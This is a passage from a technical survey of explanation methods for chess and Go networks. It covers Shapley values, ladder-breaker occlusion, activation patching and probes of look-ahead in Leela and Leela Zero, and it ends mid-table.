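Spinnato also compares Stockfish with Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gives White 0.906 and Leela gives 0.671. White's rook on f6 is worth +0.41 for Stockfish and +0.35 for Leela, while Black's queen on h8 is worth −0.30 for Stockfish and −0.35 for Leela. The Leela values come closer to explaining a network, but the full Leela engine also searches, and the paper gives no search settings for it. The position has 16 non-king pieces, so 10,000 boards cover at most 15% of the possible subsets of pieces, and some of the small differences may come from sampling.

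The black queen on h8 has only two moves. It can go to g7, where a white pawn could take it, or capture the rook on f6, where White's queen could recapture. It still has the largest value of any black piece in both maps, because many altered boards lack the pieces that confine it, leaving it with a queen's usual power.

Engine scores may also undervalue the strongest pieces. Tang and colleagues, by removing one piece at a time, derive a value of 3.77 pawns for a rook and 5.14 for a queen, compared with the traditional 5 and 9 or 10. They suspect that recent Stockfish versions tie the score to winning chances, so each further loss of material changes it less. If they are right, Spinnato's scores were compressed before he applied the logistic curve.

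All of this evidence is illustrative. Spinnato chose the positions himself, reports no error margins and doesn't test how often the values identify the pieces in a combination. He acknowledges that he ran no controlled study with learners. Tang and colleagues have far more data, but they test how well a network predicts the removal scores, and the lowest average error is about 0.65 pawns. They don't check the scores against tactics, and they acknowledge that removing one piece at a time misses interactions between pieces.

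In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) do use a quantitative test, but for a different kind of explanation. They argue that the current board alone can't show how good a move is, so they compare positions that arise several moves after each of two alternatives. A language model proposes features that should hold after the better move but not after the worse one, and Press and Golubev test these features on positions the model hasn't seen. Such a comparison could explain a king move. But they exclude forced mates, because they consider the engine's mating line an explanation in itself, and they compare only quiet positions. Their test therefore leaves out most of the positions this report covers.

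### Concepts instead of pieces

Shapley values can also divide a score among chess concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied the evaluation network in Stockfish 14.1 without search. They fitted a linear model to its scores for 100,000 positions, using 13 concepts from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation, such as material, king safety and threats. The Shapley values divide the model's r², the share of variation in the scores it explains, among the concepts. These values describe the whole collection of positions, so they can't explain a single combination.

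Material has a Shapley value of 0.412, king safety 0.019 and threats 0.004. The 13 values add up to about 0.75, but according to the paper's text, the concepts explain less than half of the variation, so the overall fit is unclear.

The network appears to take tactics into account despite the low value for threats. Pálsson and Björnsson also inspected positions in which the network and the older evaluation disagreed about which side was clearly better, and found that the network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and possible promotions, including threats that take several moves to carry out. The hand-written threat concept apparently misses much of what the network detects, so the Shapley calculation has no suitable concept to attribute it to.

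## Evidence from Go: stone interactions, captures and ladders

Removing pieces causes less trouble in Go than in chess. Go has no king, and removing any stone leaves every remaining group with at least one adjacent empty point, so the position stays legal. Go also has the ladder, a very long forced sequence whose outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

### Liberties and ladders

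A group's liberties are the empty points the opponent has to fill to capture it. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next turn.

In a ladder, Black puts a white group in atari. White extends the group onto its last liberty, which gives it two new liberties. Black fills one of these, White extends again, and Black fills a liberty on the other side. The white group grows in a zigzag along a diagonal between two walls of black stones. At the edge of the board, an extension no longer gains a second liberty, so Black captures the group. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes this as capture through "consecutive inescapable atari". In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread about the Go program Leela Zero, xela writes that reading a ladder to the end can take about 60 moves.

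A white stone on the ladder's path can change the result. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) calls such a stone a ladder breaker. When the white group reaches it, White in effect gains an extra turn and escapes.

Future moves are harder to credit in Go than in chess. A chess capture such as the one on h7 lands on an occupied square, but every Go move lands on an empty point, so the point of a future move can hold a stone now only if someone captures that stone first. Players also rarely play ladders out, as Du notes. A defender who sees that the ladder works will usually give up the stones and play elsewhere, so the score may depend on a sequence that isn't in the principal variation.

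### One distant stone

To apply attribution methods to a ladder, let the score be 1 if Black can capture the white group and 0 if not. The calculation varies only two stones, a black attacking stone that the ladder needs and the white breaker, while all others stay on the board. The score is 1 when the attacker is present and the breaker is absent, and 0 in the other three cases.

| Stone or point | Removal, no breaker on the board | Shapley value, no breaker on the board | Removal, with breaker | Shapley value, with breaker |
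|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black attacker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| White breaker | – | – | −1 | −1/2 |
| Empty points on the path | Nothing to remove | Not players | Nothing to remove | Not players |

When the ladder breaker is on the board, removing stones one at a time detects it at any distance. But this method assigns zero to the attacking stone, because White escapes with or without it. The Shapley values are nonzero for both stones, with opposite signs. The interaction between the stones is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, because the breaker cancels exactly what the attacking stone adds.

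Without the ladder breaker, the capture depends on the ladder's path being clear, and neither method can show this. A removal map therefore explains a failed ladder better than a successful one. For a successful ladder, it marks the stones at the start and leaves the rest of the diagonal blank.

Adding stones would fill this gap more easily than in chess, where a researcher has to try up to ten kinds of piece. Only white stones matter here, so testing every empty point takes fewer than 361 queries. A white stone at almost any point along the ladder's path would save the group, so a map of these effects would show the path. The map wouldn't show the order of the moves, but a player could work it out from the shape. None of the Go studies discussed here includes such a map.

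Attributions also depend on which network output they explain. A value head estimates the chance of winning the whole game, which a ladder over two unimportant stones may hardly affect. The ladder breaker would then get a small attribution even if the network had evaluated the ladder correctly. The probability of the move that starts or continues the ladder is a more sensitive output.

Some Go networks receive ladder results as input. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has one input grid that marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder, and three more for stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago. Gradient times input and integrated gradients can therefore credit an empty point because a ladder starts there. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that a separate, hardcoded module supplies this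 information to offset a known weakness of Go networks. The credit would show that the network uses the module's result, much as *PVCFA* relies on a line of play from an engine.

### Captures on a map, and the commentary beside it

*Explain Your Move* includes a Go example from MiniGo, a program trained by reinforcement learning. Four white stones threaten three black stones in the top left corner, and Black starts to surround the white stones to save its own.

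The value-based Greydanus map highlights almost every stone on the board, probably for the same reason it highlighted White's uninvolved queen in the chess position with the bishop trap. The Iyer map highlights only a few stones. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the black stones around them.

SARFA's map shows the target and the attackers well, but not where Black has to play over the next few turns. The text identifies those points, but doesn't give a line of play or show that White's replies are forced. This is also a single example, with no score for how well the map matches the fight.

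Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, come closer to addressing upcoming moves. They start from a stone a player has just placed and look for the existing stones it works with. They study the value network of ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, and explain the raw score that the network later converts into a probability.

They begin by narrowing down the relevant area. They train four networks that each see a 13-by-13 corner of the board, and nine that each see a 10-by-10 region, to imitate the full value network. For a new stone, they select the region of each size that accounts for most of the change in the score. They then run the full network and the two selected ones with and without the stone, and record how much each internal activation changes relative to its size. Finally, they pass this effect back to the input, dividing each activation's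 share among its inputs in proportion to

x_j · w_j,

where x_j is the input and w_j the weight that connects it to the activation. The final map adds up the results from all three networks.

An input of 0 gets no credit, as with gradient times input. The regional networks have only two input grids, one for each colour of stone, so their maps can't credit an empty point.

Go players then wrote possible explanations for the highlighted stones in several positions. Many of them refer to events that haven't happened yet.

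| Highlighted stone | Reason given by the players |
|---|---|
| Black stone at (7,2) | Works with the new black stone to escape from White |
| White stone at (7,4) | Is about to be captured |
| Black stone at (8,4) | Helps the new stone capture the one at (7,4) |
| White stone at (7,7) | Future white stones can escape only to the right |
| White stone at (1,6) | White will have less space to make eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive |

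All five stones were already on the board. The white stone at (7,7) is the clearest case, because the comment gives a direction of escape while the map only colours the stone. Players inferred the escape and the capture from knowing what usually happens in such shapes. The network may have learned something similar, but the map would look the same if the network had only learned that surrounded stones are bad for their owner. The map also shows the size of each stone's effect but not its sign, so helpful and harmful stones look alike.

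In a more formal test, four-dan players, roughly strong amateurs, rated how strongly each existing stone was connected with the new one. The Jaccard similarity between their ratings and the maps was 0.3633. If Ling and colleagues used the standard version for weights that add up to 1, a score of 0.3633 means the two distributions overlapped by about 53%. The players also rated the maps 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good".

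These results are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as a map that highlights only the stones nearest the new one. A new stone usually affects its neighbours most, so such a map might have done nearly as well. As in SARFA's test with expert labels, marking an empty point could not improve a map's score.

### Recurring shapes in KataGo's value network

Zhou and colleagues apply the Harsanyi interaction to KataGo's value network, with the log odds of White winning as the score v. To limit the number of queries, they select ten stones, five of each colour, and keep the others fixed. This gives 1,024 reduced boards per position.

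Their approach relies on a sparsity theorem from earlier work. Let x_T be the board on which only the selected stones in T remain, and let Ω be the small set of interactions with a considerable effect. Under certain conditions, the score of every reduced board is approximately the sum of the interactions in Ω whose stones are all present:

v(x_T) ≈ Σ_{S ∈ Ω, S ⊆ T} I(S).

The sum over all interactions is always exact, and under the theorem's conditions a few interactions are enough. One condition is that the output falls steadily as more of the input is removed, which is doubtful in Go, since removing a black stone normally improves White's score. Zhou and colleagues check the sparsity directly instead of assuming that KataGo meets the conditions, and find that 80–85% of the interactions have negligible effects.

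Most of the interactions that mattered involved many stones, which made them hard to read as general shapes. Zhou and colleagues attribute these many-stone interactions to reduced boards with far more stones of one colour than the other. Such boards are rare in KataGo's training, and its advantage score levels off on them. They therefore subtract the average score for each degree of imbalance. A further variant penalises interactions among six or more stones. With the revised method, more than 90% of the interactions in 50 game positions had only small effects.

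Both the choice of stones and the preference for small sets could hide a forced sequence. If a ladder breaker is not among the ten selected stones, it stays on every reduced board and can't appear in any interaction. A long sequence may also depend on more than five stones at once, and the penalty favours descriptions that split this dependence among smaller sets. In ladder positions, some interactions may reflect the hardcoded ladder module if the software recalculates KataGo's input features for each reduced board, as it normally would.

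One position still has about 100 to 250 important interactions, too many for a player to study. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for combinations that recur in several of them and call these coalitions. For example, the sets {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8} share the coalition {1, 3, 8}. The score of a coalition T is

φ(T) = Σ_{S ⊇ T} (|T| / |S|) · [I_and(S) + I_or(S)],

where I_and and I_or are the AND and OR interactions. Suppose that the three sets have AND interactions of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5 and that no other interaction contains the coalition. It then gets all of the 0.6, three quarters of the −0.4 and three fifths of the 0.5, so its score is 0.6.

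With guidance from professional players, Zhou and colleagues marked 50 coalitions by hand. Some of the scores made sense to the players, but others confused them. In one game, a white shape scored lower for White with an extra white stone, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. In another, they could not explain why stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 together favoured White, with a score of 1.34, while stones 1, 2, 3 and 9 favoured Black, with a score of −1.71. Starting from an even position, the first score alone would raise White's winning chances to about 79%, and the second would lower them to about 15%.

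In an appendix example, the players judged that two black stones, 6 and 7, were caught and that White was ahead, but the results for two coalitions that each contained one of these stones confused them. If the shapes had shown how the capture works, this should have been one of the easier positions to interpret. The players' agreement elsewhere is also weak evidence, because they co-wrote the paper and had no independent set of shapes to compare.

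Each extracted shape is a set of stones with a score. It does not include an order of moves or the empty points where those moves would be played. The score may reflect the outcome of a sequence, such as a capture that one side can make, but a network that had memorised the shape as favourable could produce the same shape and score.

### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

Du studied the internals of Leela Zero to find out how it evaluates ladders. The network suits this purpose because, unlike KataGo, it receives only the stone positions over the last eight time steps and the colour to move. It has no ladder module, but its policy head can evaluate at least simple ladders.

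Du created 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and Black to move. Only one board in each pair had a white ladder breaker. The move that continues the ladder had an average log probability of −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%.

This comparison is in effect an occlusion test of the breaker. A map of the ladder move's log probability would give that stone an average of −2.45, meaning its presence makes the move almost 12 times less likely. Occlusion would correctly identify the distant stone, but it would leave the path blank and would not show how the network connects the breaker with the ladder.

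Du investigated that connection with activation patching, copying internal activations from the board with the breaker into the network's calculation for the board without it. The most capable Leela Zero network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. An effect of 100% means the copied activations reproduce the whole difference between the two boards. The probabilities for the two channels in the table follow from Du's averages.

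| Activations copied from the board with the breaker | Effect | Approximate probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | 27% |
| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 118 thus carries most of the information about the breaker in only 1,805 numbers. Du also found that the channel carries this information about as early as possible. Information can spread by at most two points per layer, so in one example it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move.

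The early timing makes it unlikely that the network simulates the ladder move by move. A breaker four layers away is about seven or eight points from the ladder's start. A ladder needs about four moves, counting both sides, to advance one point diagonally, so it would take around 30 moves to reach it. But the first five layers contain only ten convolutions, the steps that pass information between neighbouring points.

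Channel 118's activations also stayed almost the same when Du moved a black stone so that the ladder disappeared, although the policy changed completely. The channel may detect something as simple as a white stone in a certain direction, which later layers combine with other signs of a ladder. Du concludes that Leela Zero probably reads ladders using simple heuristics, not internal search. Jenner and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that some form of look-ahead is important to their chess network's policy in many tactically complex positions.

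Du also found a few channels whose activations looked as if the network was playing out the ladder, but these channels had no causal role in its evaluation of the ladder. A picture of them would have coloured the empty points on the ladder's path and could have been mistaken for evidence of look-ahead. So a map can mislead even when it colours the coming moves, just as it can when it leaves them blank.

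The study covers only the policy head, simple breakers and two starting lengths, and mainly one of the four ladder directions, although related work found a similar early channel for each of the others. It is also largely unclear how channel 118 gets its information. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form it, but together they reproduce only 31.5% of the difference between the boards. The main result is still strong for ladders of this kind, because changing one channel nearly reverses the network's preference.

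### Positions that networks misread

Other Go networks often misjudge ladders, and when they do, an attribution map explains a mistaken output. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two networks trained on a million human games. One used only convolutions, which work mainly on local patterns. The other also had transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly. The convolutional network recognised ladders in human games with 59.15% accuracy, and the mixed network with 80.01%. If the task was a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, 59.15% is only a little better than guessing.

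If a network fails to account for a ladder, even an accurate occlusion map may show no importance for the ladder breaker, although that stone decides whether the ladder works. Detecting this omission requires knowing the ladder's true result, for example from a search.

Ju and colleagues also show attention maps, which indicate where the transformer blocks draw information from. They say these maps capture important concepts in Go. But unlike occlusion, an attention map doesn't measure how the output would change without a particular stone, so it can't establish that the network's judgement of a ladder depends on the breaker.

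KataGo also misevaluates large groups that form a circle. A program trained to exploit this wins over 90% of its games against KataGo by luring it into building such a group and then capturing the group. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a hypothesis from KataGo's creator, David Wu, that the network passes information around the circle and can't detect when that information returns to a point already counted. If so, an attribution map that accurately reflected the network would credit the doomed stones as though they were safe.

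Programs that solve life-and-death problems, in which a player has to save or capture a group, produce a different kind of map. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems on a full-sized board. The solvers prove their results with a tree of moves and replies, and a relevance zone marks the part of the board that matters to the group's survival. The zone can include empty points because it comes from the moves in the proof. It doesn't rank the stones by importance. It also describes the game rather than a network's evaluation, so it would be the same even if a value network misjudged the position.

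## Interventions inside a chess network: where future moves are represented

A relevance zone can include empty points because it comes from a tree of moves. A neural network has no such tree, but some chess networks have a separate internal representation of each square, occupied or empty. Researchers can therefore change what the network has computed for an empty square such as h5, even though there is no piece there to remove.

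The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word fragment in a text, and this network keeps one for each of the 64 squares on the board. The network has 15 layers, and after each layer a square's list, called its activation, contains 768 numbers. At first, a square's activation reflects little more than what stands on the square. Each layer then adds information from other squares, so the activation of an empty square can come to depend on pieces elsewhere.

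The policy head rates a move using only two of the 64 final activations, those of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Information about the next move must therefore end up on those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent later moves on their own squares in earlier layers. In the queen sacrifice on h7, information about the rook's mate would then be on h5.

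### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

A network can judge many positions without looking ahead, so the researchers wanted puzzles that it would be unlikely to solve using simple patterns alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long. To keep only the difficult ones, they discarded any puzzle in which Little Demon 2, a network with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.

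They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of the solver's moves less than 50% probability. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing a wrong line, and the researchers would not know which one to look for.

These filters and the earlier condition on the opponent's reply left 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40. The share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square rose from 47% before filtering to 83% after. Usually the solver offers a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the queen sacrifice.

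In the researchers' main example, White moves a knight to g6 and Black has to capture it with a pawn. A white rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. Like h5 in the running position, h4 is empty at the start and is where the decisive 3rd move lands.

### Copying one square from an altered board

Activation patching requires a second board that differs from the first in an important detail. Jenner and colleagues needed one for every puzzle, so they selected these boards automatically.

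Their program first generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle. Each contained one change, which was an added pawn, a removed pawn, or a piece other than a pawn moved to an empty square. The program then kept only legal boards that met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
- Leela's value head did not rate the position much higher for the solver than before.

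The second condition removed obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the first move lands. The third removed changes that give the solver a better move, such as an enemy queen left where a piece can take it. From the boards that passed, the program chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

These alterations change the material by at most one pawn, unlike the removal of White's queen in the running position. A large change in Leela's output is therefore more likely to come from the tactic.

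The researchers then ran the network on the altered board and stored all the activations. They ran it again on the original board, but replaced the activation of one square at one layer with the stored one. The resulting drop in the log odds of the correct move measures how much the output depends on the information on that square at that layer. Repeating this for every square and layer gives one map of the board per layer. A full set of maps takes 960 runs per puzzle, compared with about 30 for a map made by removing each piece in turn.

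### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the example with the knight sacrifice, the altered square is h6. The square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer.

| Part of the network | Square with the largest effect | Role of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | Differs between the two boards |
| Middle layers | h4 | The 3rd move lands there |
| Late layers | g6 | The 1st move lands there |

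The same pattern appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among the 61 squares that play none of the three roles in the table. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square named in advance against the best of 61.

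The early and late peaks follow from the design of the experiment and the network. At the input, only the altered square differs between the boards, so any effect has to start there. At the output, the policy head takes its information about the first move partly from that move's landing square. Only the peak in the middle layers is a new finding, since the architecture doesn't force the network to collect information at the landing square of a move two turns away.

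The opponent's reply has no comparable peak. In most of the puzzles, it lands on the same square as the first move, so patching can't separate the two. Even when the squares differ, patching the reply's square has little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the first move look worse. In the queen sacrifice, a map of the middle layers would probably highlight h5 but show little about the king's recapture.

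### How information moves between squares

In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one square to another. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other. This network has 15 layers with 24 heads each. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

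This head often carries information from the landing square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight for this connection is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in just over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so it is striking that one can matter this much, although its effect was smaller in most puzzles.

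L12H12 accounts for the peak's move from h4 to g6. Other heads may help work out what the rook would do on h4. The researchers inspected attention tables and found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's moves and 29 that follow a rook's. In the example, a rook head could connect h4 with the squares a rook there would attack.

To test this, they blocked the information leaving the 3rd move's landing square in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but had trouble using its consequences. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the 3rd move, so there were consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads on a random square, had little effect.

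These connections matter for the running position because White needs to know what a rook would attack from h5, which depends on the squares around h5 rather than on what stands there now. An attribution to the input can credit the rook and the bishop for the result, but it can't show that the network combined information about them at h5.

### Predicting the third move from the activations

Patching shows that the output depends on the information on h4, but it does not show what that information is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a simple model that tries to predict the 3rd move from the network's activations. Let h_y be the activation of square y, and let t₁ be the landing square of the first move. The probe gives each square y a probability of being the landing square of the 3rd move, proportional to

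exp( (U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) ),

where the matrices U and V come from training on 70% of the puzzles. The formula imitates the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

The first probe found the correct landing square in 92% of the remaining puzzles, using the activations after layer 12. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%. Blind guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the 15% shows how much a probe can learn from regularities in the puzzles alone. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what Leela learned in training.

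The probe's output is a map of the board that highlights the square where it predicts a future move will land. It is not an attribution map, because the probe learned from puzzles with known solutions and its values are predictions that don't add up to the position's score. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, but the patching results make that unlikely here because they show that the network's output depends on the same square.

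### The same squares in the value head

The experiments so far concern the choice of a move, while most of the Shapley maps in earlier sections explain the score of a position. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeat the patching and attention-head experiments using the value head's log odds of winning and obtain similar results. They expected this because the policy and value heads share almost all of the network.

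The policy head takes its information about a move from just two squares, which may be why information about the first move collects on g6. The value head compresses the activation of every square to 32 numbers and combines all 64 sets, so it can use information directly from h4. Even so, L12H12 matters about as much for the value head as for the policy head. Disabling it lowers the log odds of winning by 0.49, which would reduce a win probability of 50% to about 38%. Another attention head, L14H3, is important mainly for the value head.

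This is the most direct evidence that a value head's score can depend on information held on a future-move square. It does not show that the score is correct, because the appendix reports how much the win probability fell after each intervention but not how high it was before. A network could hold information about the mate on h4 and still give White only a moderate win probability.

### Which combinations leave a trace

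In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extends these experiments on the same network to the 5th and 7th moves. He groups the puzzles by the squares the moves land on, in order, giving each new square the next digit. The queen sacrifice on h7 has the pattern 112, because the queen and the king both land on h7 and the rook lands on h5. All three combinations that illustrate SARFA in *Explain Your Move* also have this pattern. Spinnato's double pin has the pattern 123, because the white king, the black queen and the white queen land on three different squares.

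The pattern makes a clear difference.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's landing square | Important heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the 3rd move lands elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Smaller | None stands out |
| 122 | The 3rd move captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Smallest | None stands out |

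A map of the middle layers would therefore be more likely to highlight h5 in the queen sacrifice than c8 in the double pin, although both are mating squares. In puzzles with the pattern 112, the head L12H12 plays a larger part when the 3rd move gives mate. In longer puzzles without a mate, another head, L12H17, is more active.

The same rule extends to the 5th move. Patching its landing square has a strong effect for the pattern 11223, a moderate one for 11234 and almost none for 11233. The last three digits of these patterns correspond to 112, 123 and 122. Cruz concludes that the network handles the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to the arrangement of the squares rather than to a fixed distance in time. One exception is the pattern 12334, where L12H12 mostly carries information from the 3rd move's square, although the rule predicts the 5th move's.

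The evidence for the 7th move is weak. Cruz used about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and patching the last landing square had a small effect that varied between patterns. For the pattern 1123456, a probe for the 7th move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. The paper claims that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, which is therefore best read as an upper limit.

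His probes also predicted the landing squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching these squares had little effect, so the network may use this information less directly. The opponent's 4th move was harder to predict than the solver's 5th, which suggests that the network represents its own plan more clearly than the opponent's replies.

The squares where pieces start had almost no direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had noticed this for the 3rd move and could not explain it. When Cruz grouped the 112 puzzles by how the starting squares overlap with the other squares, the results hardly changed.

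### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues looked only at the principal variation. Cruz also studied positions in which Leela gives each of two first moves at least 30% probability. He required each line to have a clear continuation and the important squares to differ between the two lines, and he excluded mates. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions.

In these positions, patching the landing square of one first move consistently made the other first move more likely. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often had the same effect, which suggests that the network compares what the two lines lead to. The results are tentative because the groups Cruz plots contain 36 to 111 puzzles, and in at least half of the puzzles the network clearly preferred one line over the other.

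He also built positions by hand in which White has two ways to mate on the third move. In one position, Leela chose neither. L12H12 still mainly connected the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly.

A highlighted square in a map of the middle layers therefore may not belong to the principal variation. It could be the destination of the decisive move, or of a move in another line that the network represented but did not select. The sign of the effect helps to distinguish the two, because patching the square from the unselected line raises the odds of the selected move.

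### What an input map and an internal map measure

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, a removal map can assign importance to the rook on d4 but not to the empty square h4, where the patching map for the middle layers has its largest effect. The two maps are compatible because the removal map shows which pieces on the current board the output depends on, while the patching map shows where the network's middle layers hold the information that distinguishes this board from a slightly altered one.

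The network computes the activation on h4 at layer 10 from the pieces on the board, so tracing its effect back to the input would lead to the rook and the other pieces involved. The effect is therefore not an extra share of the score that the removal map missed.

In the patching experiment, replacing h6's activation before the first layer with the one from the altered board is the same as altering the board, provided that only h6 differs. Patching any other square at that stage has no effect because its contents are the same on both boards, so h4's effect is exactly zero. Ten layers later, patching h4 has the largest effect of any square. An attribution map that highlights only the pieces currently on the board can therefore be completely accurate about the inputs and still omit the squares where the network represents future moves.

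The formula for integrated gradients leads to the same conclusion. Applied to the input, it gives h4 an attribution of zero because the square's piece entries match the baseline. Inside the network, h4's activation differs between the original and altered boards, so applying the formula to the activations at layer 10, with the altered board as the baseline, would not force that attribution to zero. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz computed such a map.

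For the rook's coming move, the two kinds of map are almost mirror images.

| Square | Map of the input | Typical patching map of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| d4, where the rook stands | Can receive the rook's credit | Little effect |
| h4, where the rook will land | 0 when the method removes pieces | Large effect |

An internal map has limits as a replacement for an attribution map. It differs at every layer, and someone who looked only at the last few layers would see g6 and miss h4. Its effects don't add up to the score, so it can't show how much of White's advantage comes from the mate. It also depends on the altered board, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the alteration had affected the knight's support instead of the rook's attack, the information might have travelled through other squares.

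The map also does not show which piece will land on a highlighted square, or when. Jenner and colleagues could interpret h4 because they knew the solution of the puzzle. Computing the map, unlike *PVCFA*, does not require the later moves of the principal variation, but interpreting the map usually does.

Patching tests whether the output depends on what it highlights, which a picture of activations or attention weights does not do. Replacing the activation at h4 lowers the odds of the correct move, so the peak there cannot be an illusion like the Leela Zero channels that seemed to play out a ladder.

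### How far the results extend

The averages describe a small and unusual group of positions, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead seemed likely. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They tested no quiet positions, so the results cannot show how strongly an ordinary plan would appear on the squares of its future moves.

The large share of sacrifices also raises the averages. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, most effects are similar in kind but clearly weaker. L12H12 is an exception because its single connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square matters less in those puzzles than its other 4,095 weights combined, so the head may be doing something else.

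Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the main experiments. They used the same filters to select 23,601 puzzles, and their probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 90% accuracy, close to the original 92%. They also found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller causal effects, in puzzles that the network solves in a middle layer but gets wrong in its final output. The replication supports the original measurements, but it is not independent evidence about chess networks in general because it used the same network and built on the original code.

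*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a second network, BT4, a newer Leela model. The researchers trained additional components that split the computation in each layer into features, many with a recognisable meaning. As the calculation proceeds, the information that matters for a move collects on the move's starting and landing squares. One late feature marks the landing square of the network's preferred move. When active, it is on the right square 99.2% of the time, and it marks 78.7% of all such landing squares.

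Another feature is more relevant to mating squares. Lin and colleagues describe it as marking squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate, but the rule they used to test it requires only a check. By that rule, the feature is right in 64.5% of cases. Since a queen or rook can give check from an empty square, such a feature can mark squares that a map of the pieces leaves blank. They also traced how attention heads pass on information about the squares a bishop on d3 controls, in a position where that bishop helps White's queen mate on h7. These results suggest that BT4 also represents moves on their landing squares. But they concern the next move, and Lin and colleagues did not repeat the test on the landing square of the third move.

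The word "look-ahead" is more controversial than the measurements. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) argues that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves. Such a pattern might require that a rook can reach the h-file and that nothing can block it there. The network would then need information about h4 without going through the moves in any order. Cruz also acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters less for attribution maps, because under either explanation the network holds information on a square that the input map leaves blank.

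The critique also tests the value head on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. The network chose the correct first move in just over half of them. On problems with a forced mate, it gave White an average win probability of only about 40% when it solved them and about 30% when it failed, and the length of the mate made no difference. A network that had detected the mates should have given White a much higher probability.

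This result shows that a correct first move is poor evidence that the value head has recognised the win. It doesn't refute the patching experiments, because composed problems differ from positions in real games and the network may have guessed many of the first moves. Jenner and colleagues tried to exclude such guesses by discarding puzzles in which the small network gave a correct move a probability above 10%.

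## Whether the network's output rests on the combination at all

In p.b.'s test on composed problems, a value head gave White only a 40% chance in a position with a forced mate. A score that low reflects little of the mate, so an attribution map of it may correctly leave the mating pieces blank. The same map would be wrong for a network whose score does depend on the mate, so readers can't tell whether a blank map is correct unless someone tests the network.

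### Breaking the combination on purpose

The most direct test is to change the board so that the combination fails while nearly everything else stays the same. In the running example, a researcher could move White's bishop to a square where it no longer guards g6. White keeps the same pieces, but the black king can now escape. The table gives invented win probabilities for three networks, and the verdict on a map that gives the bishop no credit.

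| Network | Original position | Bishop moved | A map without credit for the bishop |
|---|---|---|---|
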